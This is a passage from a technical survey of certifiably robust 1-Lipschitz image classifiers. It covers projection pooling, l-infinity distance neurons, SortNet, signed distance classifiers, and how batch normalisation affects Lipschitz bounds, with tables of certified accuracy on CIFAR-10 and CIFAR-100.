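A signed distance can certify a larger radius than the maximum, as the point (3, 4) also shows. Suppose the rays were the decision boundary of a two-class classifier and the layer's output were its score. The boundary point nearest to (3, 4) is the tip, at distance 5. Projection pooling would certify a radius of exactly 5, while the maximum, which has the same boundary, would certify only 4.

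Outside the region behind the tip, the layer is piecewise linear with two gradients, and the angle between them is π − 2θ. At θ = 0 the gradients point in opposite directions, as in an absolute value. At π/4 they are perpendicular, as in a maximum, and at π/2 they coincide, so the layer is linear. Over the same range, the region where the layer equals the norm shrinks from half the plane to a quarter to nothing. No value of θ makes the layer equal the norm everywhere, although Singla and Feizi used the norm as their example to argue for a more expressive layer. A manifold consisting of one learnable point u would allow this, because the layer would then output ‖x − u‖, which equals the norm when u = 0.

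The formula gives the true signed distance only for θ between 0 and π/2. In a wider wedge, some interior points are nearest to the tip, and the formula is wrong for them. At θ = 3π/4, for example, it gives about −0.71 for the point (1, 0), whose signed distance is −1. The certificate would still hold if training pushed θ past π/2. The formula would then become |y| cos θ − x sin θ over the whole plane, which is 1-Lipschitz because it is continuous and has slope 1 on both sides of the line y = 0.

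### Richer curves and larger groups

Two rays give the network a single number to learn per boundary. Singla and Feizi also describe boundaries made of many straight segments joined at learnable points. To find the distance from x to the segment between a and b, a program computes

t = (x − a)·(b − a) / ‖b − a‖²,

replaces t by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it is above 1, and measures the distance from x to a + t(b − a). The distance to the whole curve is the smallest of the distances to its segments. For the segment from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and the point (5, 1), t is 1.25. The program reduces it to 1, so the nearest point is (4, 0) and the distance is √2.

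A closed curve with K corners has 2K learnable coordinates and needs K such calculations for each pair of values, but they can run in parallel. If the curve doesn't cross itself, it has an inside and an outside, so the layer can output a signed distance.

Larger groups would shrink the signal faster, since each group of n values becomes one value, but describing the boundary would take many more pieces. A boundary that divides n-dimensional space has n − 1 dimensions. If each of these is divided into ten, the boundary has 10 pieces for n = 2, 100 for n = 3 and 100,000 for n = 6.

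A curved manifold might need fewer parameters, but the program would usually have to search for the nearest point numerically. The theorem covers the true minimum distance. If the search settles on a point that isn't the nearest, it returns too large a distance, and this error can appear or disappear suddenly as the input moves. The computed function may then jump, and a certificate that treats it as 1-Lipschitz would be false.

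Singla and Feizi avoid these difficulties by pooling only pairs. They describe their results as preliminary and leave the design of better curves to future work.

### The other change in the experiment

The best results reported with projection pooling come from networks that also have a different last layer, so the two effects need separating.

In a strictly 1-Lipschitz network, the last weight matrix usually has orthonormal rows, one per class. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, argue that this hinders learning when there are many classes, because changing one row's direction forces the others to change too, to stay perpendicular. They propose last-layer normalisation, which keeps every row at length 1 but leaves its direction free. The certified radius is then calculated with the tighter formula that Tsuzuku and colleagues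 gave for networks with a linear last layer, which agrees with the standard one when the rows are perpendicular. On CIFAR-100, last-layer normalisation raised the accuracy of LipConvnet-15 by 4.80 percentage points and its certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 by 4.71 points.

Singla and Feizi's later method, CRC-Lip, replaces the linear last layer with a small network h that has one hidden layer and no Lipschitz constraint. Let g be the 1-Lipschitz part of the network, which maps an image x to features g(x). If the prediction of h cannot change within a distance R of g(x), the whole network's prediction cannot change within R of x, because moving the image by some distance moves its features by at most that distance.

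The method finds R with a curvature-based robustness certificate, which bounds the second derivatives of h. These bounds make the search for the nearest decision boundary a convex optimisation problem. CRC-Lip also changes the training by adversarially perturbing the features instead of the image and adding a penalty on the curvature of h.

The optimisation is slow with 100 classes, so on CIFAR-100 Singla and Feizi check only the ten highest-scoring classes. Since h is unconstrained, a lower-scoring class could in principle overtake the predicted class within a shorter distance. The CIFAR-100 figures for CRC-Lip therefore do not strictly rule out a switch to one of the other 90 classes.

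### How much the pooling contributed

Singla and Feizi trained LipConvnets of eight depths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with one run per configuration. Their baseline takes the maximum of each channel pair and uses last-layer normalisation. The table gives certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255, in percent. "Projection" changes the baseline only by replacing the maximum with projection pooling, and "both" also adds CRC-Lip.

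| n | CIFAR-10, maximum | CIFAR-10, projection | CIFAR-10, both | CIFAR-100, maximum | CIFAR-100, projection | CIFAR-100, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.09 | 62.17 | 67.13 | 32.45 | 33.51 | 36.05 |
| 10 | 62.82 | 62.02 | 66.75 | 34.33 | 34.01 | 36.60 |
| 15 | 62.75 | 63.14 | 66.99 | 34.52 | 34.12 | 37.50 |
| 20 | 63.31 | 63.25 | 66.45 | 33.99 | 32.75 | 38.54 |
| 25 | 62.46 | 60.13 | 66.28 | 32.08 | 31.87 | 39.27 |
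| 30 | 59.65 | 59.17 | 66.05 | 33.08 | 31.53 | 38.77 |
| 35 | 57.18 | 56.71 | 65.94 | 30.36 | 28.65 | 39.01 |
| 40 | 55.74 | 54.22 | 65.51 | 28.53 | 27.09 | 38.69 |

The paper's headline gains are 3.82 points on CIFAR-10 (from 63.31% to 67.13%) and 4.75 points on CIFAR-100 (from 34.52% to 39.27%). Each is the difference between the best baseline network and the best network with both changes, which have different depths.

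Projection pooling alone produces no such gain. Averaged over the eight depths, it lowers certified robust accuracy by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.73 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy by 2.08 points for the shallowest network but lowers it by 1.52 points for the deepest. The best network with projection pooling alone also scores slightly below the best baseline on both datasets.

These averages are small compared with the likely variation between runs. Singla and Feizi also retrained the baseline networks with a faster, approximate method of computing the convolutions' gradients, which should hardly affect the scores, yet the CIFAR-10 scores changed by between −1.26 and +0.41 points. The projection-pooling networks probably used the faster method too. Compared with the retrained baselines, projection pooling lowers the average by only 0.10 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 points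 on CIFAR-100, so the data are consistent with no average effect.

However, the effect of projection pooling may depend on depth. At the larger radii of 72/255 and 108/255 on CIFAR-10, it helped all four of the shallower networks and hurt all four of the deeper ones. At 108/255, the difference ranged from +2.29 points at n = 5 to −2.18 at n = 40. The number of pools cannot explain this, because every LipConvnet has five. The pattern is less clear on CIFAR-100. Repeated runs of the shallowest and deepest networks would show whether the pattern is real.

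Adding CRC-Lip to the networks with projection pooling raised certified robust accuracy by 3.2 to 11.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.5 to 11.6 points on CIFAR-100, with the largest gains in the deepest networks. Most of the reported improvement therefore comes from the new last layer and the way it is trained. No run combines CRC-Lip with max pooling, so the experiments don't show how projection pooling affects the best networks.

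The effect is small plausibly because the two layers are geometrically similar. Both are 1-Lipschitz, both preserve the gradient's length, and they agree on most inputs when θ is near π/4. Greater expressiveness also does not guarantee larger certificates. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) presents an activation that lets networks fit functions that MaxMin networks cannot, but notes that this does not obviously improve certified robust accuracy.

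### What later networks used instead

No later network appears to have adopted projection pooling. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) include the combined LipConvnet-20 result in their comparison, with 66.5% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. They label it "SOC-20+CRC", after the convolution and the last layer, with no mention of the pooling.

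LipConvnet has also been used with other ways of shrinking the image. *Group and Shuffle* (2024) tests a new orthogonal convolution in a version where the last convolution of each block shrinks the image. With the original skew orthogonal convolutions, this LipConvnet-15 reaches 43.15% accuracy and 29.18% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Singla and Feizi's baseline of the same depth, with max pooling and last-layer normalisation, reaches 48.06% and 34.52%. The gap is close to the earlier gain from last-layer normalisation alone, which suggests that the pooling contributes little, though comparisons between separate studies are rough.

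Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, report that certified networks seldom contain pooling, batch normalisation or attention, because these modules have loose Lipschitz bounds or none. This objection doesn't apply to projection pooling on separate pairs, whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, but pooling may still be unnecessary. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that networks do not need layers such as max pooling to generalise well, because a single architecture can reach either 93.2% accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on the training loss.

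The distance layer that came into wide use is the simplest one, ℓ2-norm pooling, in which the manifold is a fixed point with nothing to learn. LipNeXt's experiments don't show how much switching to it matters, but Lai and colleagues tested this directly on ImageNet by replacing the learnable shrinking layer in LiResNet with ℓ2-norm pooling. With the same loss function, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 48.8%, and certified robust accuracy at 36/255 rose from 36.6% to 37.1%. At 72/255 and 108/255, certified robust accuracy rose by only 0.1 points.

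## Networks and classifiers built from distances

Two other designs rely on distances more heavily than projection pooling, which uses them only to shrink a signal. In an ℓ∞-distance network, every neuron outputs a distance, which makes the network 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ with no constraint on its weights. A signed distance classifier uses the ℓ2 distance from the input to the decision boundary as its score, so the certified radius is exact if the score is exact.

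### A neuron that outputs a distance

An ordinary neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced it with

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

where w is a learned point with as many entries as the input, and b is a learned bias. For x = (3, 1, 0.5) and w = (1, 2, 0), the largest difference is 2, so the output is 2 + b. The neuron is already nonlinear and needs no activation. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the class scores are the negatives of its outputs, because a small distance means a close match.

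Moving the input from x to y changes each neuron's output by at most ‖x − y‖∞, by the distance theorem. The change in a layer's output, measured in ℓ∞, is the largest change in any one neuron, so the same bound holds for a layer of any width. Each layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and so is the whole network, which gives it a certified radius of half the margin.

The usual ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10 lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 8/255. If all 3,072 values in an image change by that much, the ℓ2 length of the change is 1.74, about twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 used in the earlier tables. An ℓ2 certificate at radius 36/255 therefore gives little information about robustness under this test.

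### Why Euclidean distances cannot be stacked this way

Suppose n neurons read the same input and each outputs the ℓ2 distance from that input to its own learned point. Each neuron is 1-Lipschitz, but all n neurons read every input value, so by the sharing-count rule the layer's Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is at most √n.

The bound of √n is exact no matter where the n learned points lie. When the input is far from all of them, the directions from the points to the input are nearly the same. Moving the input a further distance t in that direction raises every output by almost t, so the output vector moves by almost t√n. For example, with learned points 0 and 1 on a line, moving the input from 2 to 3 changes the outputs from (2, 1) to (3, 2), a distance of √2.

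With the 5,120 neurons per layer that Zhang and colleagues used, each layer's Lipschitz constant of √n is about 72, and the bound for two layers is 5,120. Dividing each layer's output by √n would reduce its constant to 1, but would also shrink distances around inputs where the neurons' gradients point in different directions.

A layer of n ℓp-distance units has Lipschitz constant n^(1/p) when its inputs and outputs are both measured in the ℓp norm. The constant falls to 1 only at p = ∞. At p = 1 it is n, so the ℓ1 distances that AdderNet uses to avoid multiplications give it no useful certificate.

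### What distance neurons can compute

Max pooling over bounded inputs is a special case of an ℓ∞-distance layer, even with overlapping windows. Suppose all inputs lie between −1 and 1. A neuron with w = (−10, 0, 0) and b = −10 outputs x₁, because the first difference, x₁ + 10, is at least 9 and the others are at most 1 in absolute value. Setting several entries of w to −10 gives the maximum of the corresponding inputs.

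Zhang and colleagues proved that these networks can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, on any bounded region and to any accuracy ε. Their proof covers the region with a grid fine enough that every input has a grid point within ε/2. At each grid point z, it places an upside-down pyramid-shaped function

g(z) − ‖x − z‖∞,

where g is the target. No pyramid rises above g, because g cannot fall faster than the pyramid does. At any input, the pyramid of a grid point within ε/2 is at most ε below g. The maximum of all the pyramids is therefore within ε of g everywhere.

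A network of width d + 2 can compute this maximum for d inputs. In each layer, d neurons carry the input forward, one builds the pyramids in turn, and one keeps the highest value so far. The depth grows with the number of grid points, which is exponential in d. The theorem rules out a basic gap in what the networks can represent, but the network it constructs is far too deep to build for images.

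### Training with a softer distance

The gradient of an ℓ∞ distance has a single non-zero entry, at the position where x and w differ most. One training image therefore adjusts only one of a neuron's 5,120 weights. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network directly, fewer than 1% of its parameters changed during a full pass through the data.

Training used the ℓp distance in place of the ℓ∞ distance to spread the gradient over more entries. For differences of 3 and 4, the gradient is (0.60, 0.80) at p = 2, (0.12, 0.92) at p = 8 and (0, 1) at p = ∞. On CIFAR-10, training ran for 100 passes through the data at p = 8, then 650 passes as p rose to 1,000, and finally 50 passes at p = ∞. The finished network uses only ℓ∞ distances, so its certificate is valid.

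Using the softer distance raised certified robust accuracy at 8/255 from 7.02% with direct training to 32.56%. Starting each layer as a copy of its input and penalising large weights in the ℓp norm raised it further to 33.30%, while the usual ℓ2 penalty lowered it to 29.01%. The networks also centre each layer's outputs, which would otherwise grow with depth because distances are never negative.

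Adding a small ordinary network on top raised the figure to 35.42%, but accuracy fell from 56.80% to 50.80%. As in CRC-Lip, only the small network needs its own certificate, which here comes from bound propagation.

### Why the first networks certified too little

With the softer ℓp distance, a layer can have an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant as large as d^(1/p), because raising all d inputs by t moves the input by t in ℓ∞ but by t·d^(1/p) in ℓp. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, calculated a bound of about 568 on the Lipschitz constant of the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8. The bound falls to about 1.05 at p = 1,000. Early in training, when p is small, the network can therefore produce large margins that certify almost nothing, and these margins shrink as p rises.

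The original loss function had a target margin of 80/255, five times what a radius of 8/255 requires. Only 1.62% of the training images had reached it by the end of training. Because almost every image fell short, minimising the loss meant raising the average margin, with no priority for images close to being certified. Lowering the target made the results worse, because images then met it too easily while p was small.

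The follow-up paper combines two losses. Cross-entropy, which always falls as the margin grows, dominates while p is small, and its weight decays towards zero as p increases. The other loss then pushes correctly classified images towards a set margin and has no effect on misclassified ones. With the same architecture, certified robust accuracy rose from 33.30% to 40.06% at 8/255 and from 19.28% to 29.04% at 16/255, so much of the weakness of the first networks was due to training.

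The same paper shows that two layers are enough to certify an entire training set. The first layer has one neuron per training image, which outputs the distance from the input to that image. The second layer outputs, for each class, the negative of the distance from the input to the nearest training image in that class. If training images from different classes are always more than 2r apart, every training image has a margin above 2r and a certified radius above r.

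For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, so a radius of 8/255 is easily achievable. But this network only memorises its training images, and the result does not guarantee accuracy on new ones.

### What ordinary constrained networks cannot represent

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues investigated why ordinary 1-Lipschitz networks perform badly in ℓ∞. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in this norm if the absolute values of the weights in each row add up to at most 1. Suppose a network of such layers, with elementwise 1-Lipschitz activations, has to compute the logical OR of d values that are each 0 or 1. Any two different input vectors are 1 apart, so a certified radius of 1/2 should be possible.

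To see why the network cannot achieve it, start with all zeros and switch on one input at a time, resetting it before the next:

1. Switching on input i changes a first-layer neuron by at most the absolute value of its ith weight. Added up over all d inputs, these changes total at most 1.
2. Activations cannot increase the changes. Each neuron in the next layer combines earlier neurons with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, so its changes also total at most 1. The same holds at every depth.
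3. The changes in the two class scores together total at most 2, so some input changes them by at most 2/d.
4. Since that switch reverses the correct answer, the change has to cover the margin before it and the margin after it. One of these margins is therefore at most 1/d, which gives a certified radius of at most 1/(2d).

Zhang and colleagues proved this limit for every non-constant function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, including AND, majority and parity. With 3,072 inputs, the limit is about 0.04 on the 0 to 255 scale. It doesn't cap accuracy on CIFAR-10, because recognising photographs is a different task, but it shows that such networks perform poorly on very simple rules. A distance neuron that computes the maximum solves OR with the full radius of 1/2.

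The paper also proves that no such network can approximate the maximum well. Its worst-case error on inputs between 0 and 1 is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d), while always outputting 1/2 gives a worst-case error of 1/2. The bound holds even when the activation is the absolute value, which preserves the gradient norm, so preserving the gradient norm is not enough to approximate the maximum well in ℓ∞. The result does not carry over to ℓ2.

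Sorting values in pairs, as MaxMin does, avoids the limit only in deep networks. Finding the maximum of 3,072 inputs by pairwise comparisons, for example, takes more than 12 layers. Some Boolean functions (rules that map zeros and ones to a zero or a one) need a depth proportional to the number of inputs, d. A two-layer ℓ∞-distance network can represent all Boolean functions, though it may have to be extremely wide.

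This could explain why a shallow MaxMin network certified only 2.0% of MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, while the first distance network certified 92.64%. Zhang and colleagues had earlier suggested that the constraint on MaxMin's weight matrices makes training difficult, and this may also contribute to the gap.

### SortNet

Zhang and colleagues combined sorting and distances in SortNet. Each neuron adds its own bias to every input value, applies an activation σ to each, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum:

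w · sort(σ(x + b)), with absolute weights adding up to at most 1.

The weighted sum of the sorted values is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. If no value changes by more than t, the kth largest value also changes by at most t, and taking the weighted sum cannot increase that change.

If all the weight is on the largest value, a SortNet neuron computes the maximum entry of σ(x + b). When σ leaves values unchanged and the biases are zero, this is the ordinary maximum of the entries of x. When σ is the absolute value, it is the ℓ∞ distance from x to −b, so SortNet can represent every ℓ∞-distance network.

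Full sorting is slow, so the practical version fixes the weights at 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, for some ρ between 0 and 1. In training, it keeps each non-negative value with probability 1 − ρ, replaces the others with zero, and takes the maximum. The largest value is kept with probability 1 − ρ. The second largest becomes the maximum if it is kept and the largest is not, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ. The result therefore equals the weighted sum on average, without any sorting.

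### Certified accuracy in ℓ∞

The table compares these networks on CIFAR-10 with three methods that certify ordinary networks. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses constant upper and lower bounds, CROWN-IBP adds linear bounds, and COLT uses an exact but slow solver. The networks tested at the two radii differ, so each radius has its own accuracy column. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy (2/255) | Certified at 2/255 | Accuracy (8/255) | Certified at 8/255 |
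|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 78.4 | 60.5 | 51.7 | 27.5 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 53.97 | 45.98 | 33.06 |
| IBP, improved training | 66.84 | 52.85 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| Distance network, first version | 60.33 | 50.94 | 56.80 | 33.30 |
| Distance network, new loss | 60.61 | 54.12 | 54.30 | 40.06 |
| SortNet | 65.96 | 56.67 | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| SortNet with a small ordinary network | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.13 | 39.99 |

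At a radius of 8/255, the new loss added 6.8 points to the distance network, and sorting in SortNet added only another 0.3. SortNet's advantage is clearer at 2/255. COLT does better than SortNet at that radius but takes about 100,000 seconds to certify the test set, compared with 8 seconds for SortNet.

Without changing the network, a better certifier could raise SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 from 40.39% to at most 41.50%, the share of images SortNet classified correctly under a strong known attack.

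SortNet also reached 9.54% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation radius of 1/255, with images reduced to 64×64 pixels, compared with the previous best of 8.73%. These comparisons date from 2022, so the ranking may have changed since.

### When the score is the distance to the boundary

A certified radius calculated from a margin is usually smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. A two-class signed distance classifier removes this gap because its score f(x) is the signed distance from x to the boundary. No perturbation shorter than |f(x)| can reach the boundary, but one of exactly that length does, so |f(x)| is the largest possible certified radius.

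The gradient also gives the nearest boundary point, x − f(x)∇f(x), wherever that point is unique. For f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1 and x = (3, 4), the score is 4 and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Moving 4 units against the gradient leads to (0.6, 0.8), which is on the circle of radius 1.

With more than two classes, the difference between any two scores has to be the signed distance to the boundary between those two classes. The certified radius is then the whole margin, without the usual division by √2. This is partly a change of scale, because if the last layer's rows are perpendicular and have length 1/√2, the difference between any two rows has length 1, and the division is already included in the weights.

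A signed distance has a gradient of length 1 wherever it is differentiable. A function that is smooth and has this property over the whole space must be linear plus a constant, which is too simple for classifying images. Useful signed distances therefore have sharp points or folds, as ‖x‖ − 1 does at the origin.

### What a lower score still guarantees

If a network is 1-Lipschitz, the absolute value of its score never exceeds the distance to the boundary, so it is always a valid certified radius. Poor training can make this value smaller than the distance, so a low score does not prove that an adversarial example is nearby, and the formula for the nearest boundary point may give a point short of the boundary.

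A gradient of length 1 almost everywhere does not guarantee that the score equals the distance to the decision boundary. For example, suppose a function on a line equals x up to x = 1, falls to 0.5 at x = 1.5, and then rises again with slope 1. Its only zero is at x = 0, so the point x = 3 is 3 away from the boundary, but its score is only 2. The score equals the distance near the boundary, but because the function falls between x = 1 and x = 1.5, the score is one unit too low from x = 1.5 onward.

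### Unitary-gradient networks

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues built an approximate signed distance classifier in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (2023). In their network, the difference between any two class scores has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, because any two rows of the last layer's weight matrix differ by a vector of length 1 and every earlier layer is gradient norm preserving.

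Brau and colleagues use rearrangement to add channels, because no layer in their network can have more outputs than inputs. The network has five blocks, each with two orthogonal convolutions followed by a rearrangement, then two orthogonal fully connected layers and the special last layer.

The certified radius, divided by the length of the shortest successful perturbation an attack algorithm found, measures how close the scores come to the true distance. The attack may miss shorter perturbations, so the true ratios could be higher. "Normalised" inputs have each colour channel centred and divided by its standard deviation.

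| Network | Accuracy, raw inputs (%) | Accuracy, normalised (%) | Radius / attack distance, raw | Radius / attack distance, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, 9 layers | 66.4 | 78.7 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Li and colleagues' larger network | 72.2 | 79.0 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| LipConvnet-5 | 68.8 | 78.0 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Unitary-gradient network | 70.4 | 72.6 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

On normalised inputs, the unitary-gradient network's certificates are nearly exact. The ratio is lower for raw inputs at least partly because the attack there had to produce valid pixel values, which can require a larger perturbation. The certificate is computed without that constraint.

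The radius can be small even when the ratio is high, because the boundary may pass close to the images. The network is also 5 to 6 points less accurate than the others on normalised inputs.

Enlarging the images to 256×256 pixels raised the network's accuracy on raw inputs to 78.5%, and it then certified more images than the other networks at every radius tested, up to 0.5. However, the comparison favours it because copying each pixel into an 8×8 block multiplies distances by 8, so a radius of 0.5 on the enlarged image would guarantee only 0.0625 on the original. The other networks first sampled the enlarged images back down to 32×32, so they did not benefit from this increase.

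### Learning a distance from one class

Training data for anomaly detectors often contain normal examples but none of the anomalies the detectors should catch. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to output the signed distance to the edge of the region that normal data occupy, positive inside and negative outside.

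Their method generates artificial anomalies and trains a 1-Lipschitz network to separate them from the real data. With y = 1 for real examples and y = −1 for artificial ones, the loss is

λ max(0, m − y f(x)) − y f(x).

The first term penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or within a margin m of it. The last term pushes the two groups' scores as far apart as the Lipschitz constraint allows, which encourages a slope of 1. If the artificial anomalies fill the space around the data except for a gap of 2m, the best possible f equals the signed distance plus m.

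In high dimensions, random points rarely land near the edge of the data, so the method moves them along the network's gradient towards its current boundary. If the score were an exact distance, one full step would reach the boundary. The method varies the step length to spread the points out and alternates between moving points and training the network.

Béthune and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random normal example scores higher than a random anomaly. Guessing gives 50%. An attack of ℓ2 size ε can lower a normal example's score by up to ε and raise an anomaly's by up to ε, so subtracting 2ε from every normal score gives a certified AUROC without running any attacks.

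On MNIST, with each digit in turn as the normal class, the distance method had an average AUROC of 95.5% and a certified AUROC of 78.4% at 36/255. Deep SVDD, an established method without certificates, reached 94.8%. On CIFAR-10, the distance method reached 57.4%, against 64.8% for Deep SVDD. Its certified AUROC at 36/255 was 38.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The guarantee applies to the boundary the network has learned, which may differ from the true edge of the normal data. Euclidean distance between pixels is also a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same kind of object. When Béthune and colleagues trained on cats and treated dogs as anomalies, the AUROC barely exceeded 55%.

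## Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel of a signal so that its values have a standard mean and spread. For channel i, it computes

yᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ) / √(σᵢ² + ε) + βᵢ.

Here μᵢ and σᵢ² are the channel's mean and variance, γᵢ and βᵢ are a learned scale and offset, and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes the mean and variance from the current batch of images. At inference, it uses running averages from training. The two modes have different Lipschitz constants, and only inference mode allows a certificate for a single image.

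### Fixed statistics at inference

With saved statistics, everything in the formula except xᵢ is a fixed number. The layer multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest of the multipliers:

maxᵢ |γᵢ| / √(σᵢ² + ε).

This value is exact because, when two inputs differ only in the channel with the largest multiplier, the layer scales the distance between them by that multiplier. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) gives the same formula, without ε, for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

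If a channel has σ² = 0.01 and γ = 1, its multiplier is about 10. One such channel gives the whole layer a constant of 10, even if every other channel has a multiplier of 1. Three of these layers in an otherwise 1-Lipschitz network give a bound of 1,000, and ten give 10¹⁰. With a bound of 1,000, a margin of 1 certifies a radius of only 0.0007. The multiplier is largest for a channel that hardly varied during training, and it approaches |γ|/√ε as σ² approaches zero. This limit is about 316 for γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵.

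At inference, batch normalisation has a finite Lipschitz constant that is easy to compute, but ordinary training does nothing to limit that constant. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) write in *Orthogonium*, a paper on their library of Lipschitz layers, that batch normalisation "destroys Lipschitz control". This is more accurate than saying, as people sometimes do, that it is not Lipschitz.

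Batch normalisation can also undo a constraint on the preceding layer's weights, as the first section explained. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) reports this effect in trained networks. Lowering the limit on a convolution's largest singular value increased the Lipschitz constant of the batch normalisation layer after it. The constant of the two layers together fell only slightly, and it stayed well above 1 even when the convolution's own constant was 1.

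### Batch statistics during training

In training mode, the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Suppose a batch has two images, with values 0 and 2 in some channel. Their mean and standard deviation are both 1, so with γ = 1, β = 0 and a negligible ε, the outputs are −1 and 1. If the second image's value changes to −2, the mean becomes −1 and the first image's output changes from −1 to 1, even though the first image is the same.

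A certificate in training mode has to treat the whole batch as the input. It covers perturbations to any of the images but holds only for that batch, and the same image may get a different prediction in another batch. To certify single images, the network has to run in inference mode.

Roulet and Harchaoui (2020), in *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks*, bound the constant for whole batches. They split the layer into two steps. The first subtracts the mean, which never magnifies a distance. The second divides the vector v of a channel's n centred values by

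s = √(‖v‖²/n + ε).

For γ = 1, they obtain a bound of 2/√ε, or about 632 at ε = 10⁻⁵.

The exact constant is half of this. The second step multiplies a small change perpendicular to v by 1/s, and a small change along v by ε/s³. Since s is at least √ε, both factors are at most 1/√ε. Both equal 1/√ε when v = 0, that is, when every image in the batch has the same value in that channel. With learned scales, the constant is at most max |γᵢ|/√ε.

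In training mode, batch normalisation has a finite Lipschitz constant unless ε is zero. With ε at zero, a batch of two images with values 0 and t gives outputs of −1 and 1 for any positive t, however small, and these swap when t is negative.

A larger ε lowers the bound but weakens the normalisation. Roulet and Harchaoui estimated how sensitive the output of VGG, a 16-layer image classifier, is to its weights. Adding batch normalisation raised the estimate at ε = 0.01 and lowered it at ε = 100. But at ε = 100, the layer divides a channel of variance 1 by about 10.0 and a channel of variance 4 by about 10.2, so it hardly normalises them.

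### Exponential growth with depth

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that in training mode a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix is orthogonal. They write a batch as a matrix with one row per image and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies this matrix by an orthogonal matrix and then divides every column by its length. The basic version of the network has no activations and does not subtract the mean. For every depth d, there are weights that give the network a Lipschitz constant of at least C·e^(cd), for positive constants C and c that do not depend on d.

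The proof follows two batches through the network. In the first, the columns are linearly dependent, so one is a combination of the others. The second batch differs from the first by an exponentially small amount, but its columns are independent. With well-chosen weights, each layer pushes the second batch's columns further apart until they are nearly perpendicular. The first batch's columns stay dependent at every layer, so the two batches end up at least a fixed distance apart.

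This version of the theorem leaves out ε. Without ε, even a single layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because reversing the sign of a column of length t moves the input by 2t but the output by 2, however small t is. The growth with depth is more informative when ε is present, and Soleymani and colleagues remark that their conclusion still holds in that case.

Standard batch normalisation with γ = 1 can make a network's Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth. Suppose every weight matrix in a d-layer network is the identity and one channel has the same value for every image. Each layer then multiplies a tiny deviation in that channel by about 1/√ε, as long as the deviation remains small compared with √ε. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore ε^(−d/2), which is already 100,000 for two layers when ε = 10⁻⁵.

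Soleymani and colleagues also turn their example into a two-class classifier by adding a linear layer. At every depth, its score for one of the two batches differs from zero by at least a fixed amount, but a perturbation no larger than a constant times e^(−cd) changes the predicted class. The true distance to the decision boundary is therefore exponentially small, so no certification method could correctly give a large radius there.

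Subtracting the mean doesn't prevent the growth. If a batch has more images than features, the same example works with columns that already average to zero, which mean subtraction leaves unchanged. The growth also remains after adding ReLU, because with β = 2 every value entering ReLU is positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and the next layer's mean subtraction removes the offset.

These constructed examples are weak evidence about trained networks because their weights were selected to cause the growth and the perturbation can alter the whole batch. When Soleymani and colleagues tested random pairs of nearby inputs, the factor by which the network magnified the distance between them hardly rose with depth, even at the 95th percentile. The mechanism disappears at inference because the layer no longer computes statistics from its input. The product of the layers' constants may still be very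 large, but it is fixed and computable.

Soleymani and colleagues tested a related idea on trained networks. They added several kinds of noise of equal strength to images from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Independent noise on each pixel did more damage than noise that changed only the singular values of the image, treated as a matrix of pixels. They see this as support for their theory, since pixel noise makes the columns of that matrix more independent. But the theorem concerns a different matrix, in which each row is a whole image. Noise that was constant along each row or column of the image also did more damage than the singular-value noise, although it often left the columns no more independent than before.

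They also compared small networks with and without batch normalisation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The normalised networks often stayed accurate at low noise but lost accuracy abruptly as the noise increased, while the others lost it gradually. This suggests that batch normalisation can make a network more fragile, but tests with random noise don't measure the worst case, which a certificate has to cover.

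### Merging the layer with a convolution

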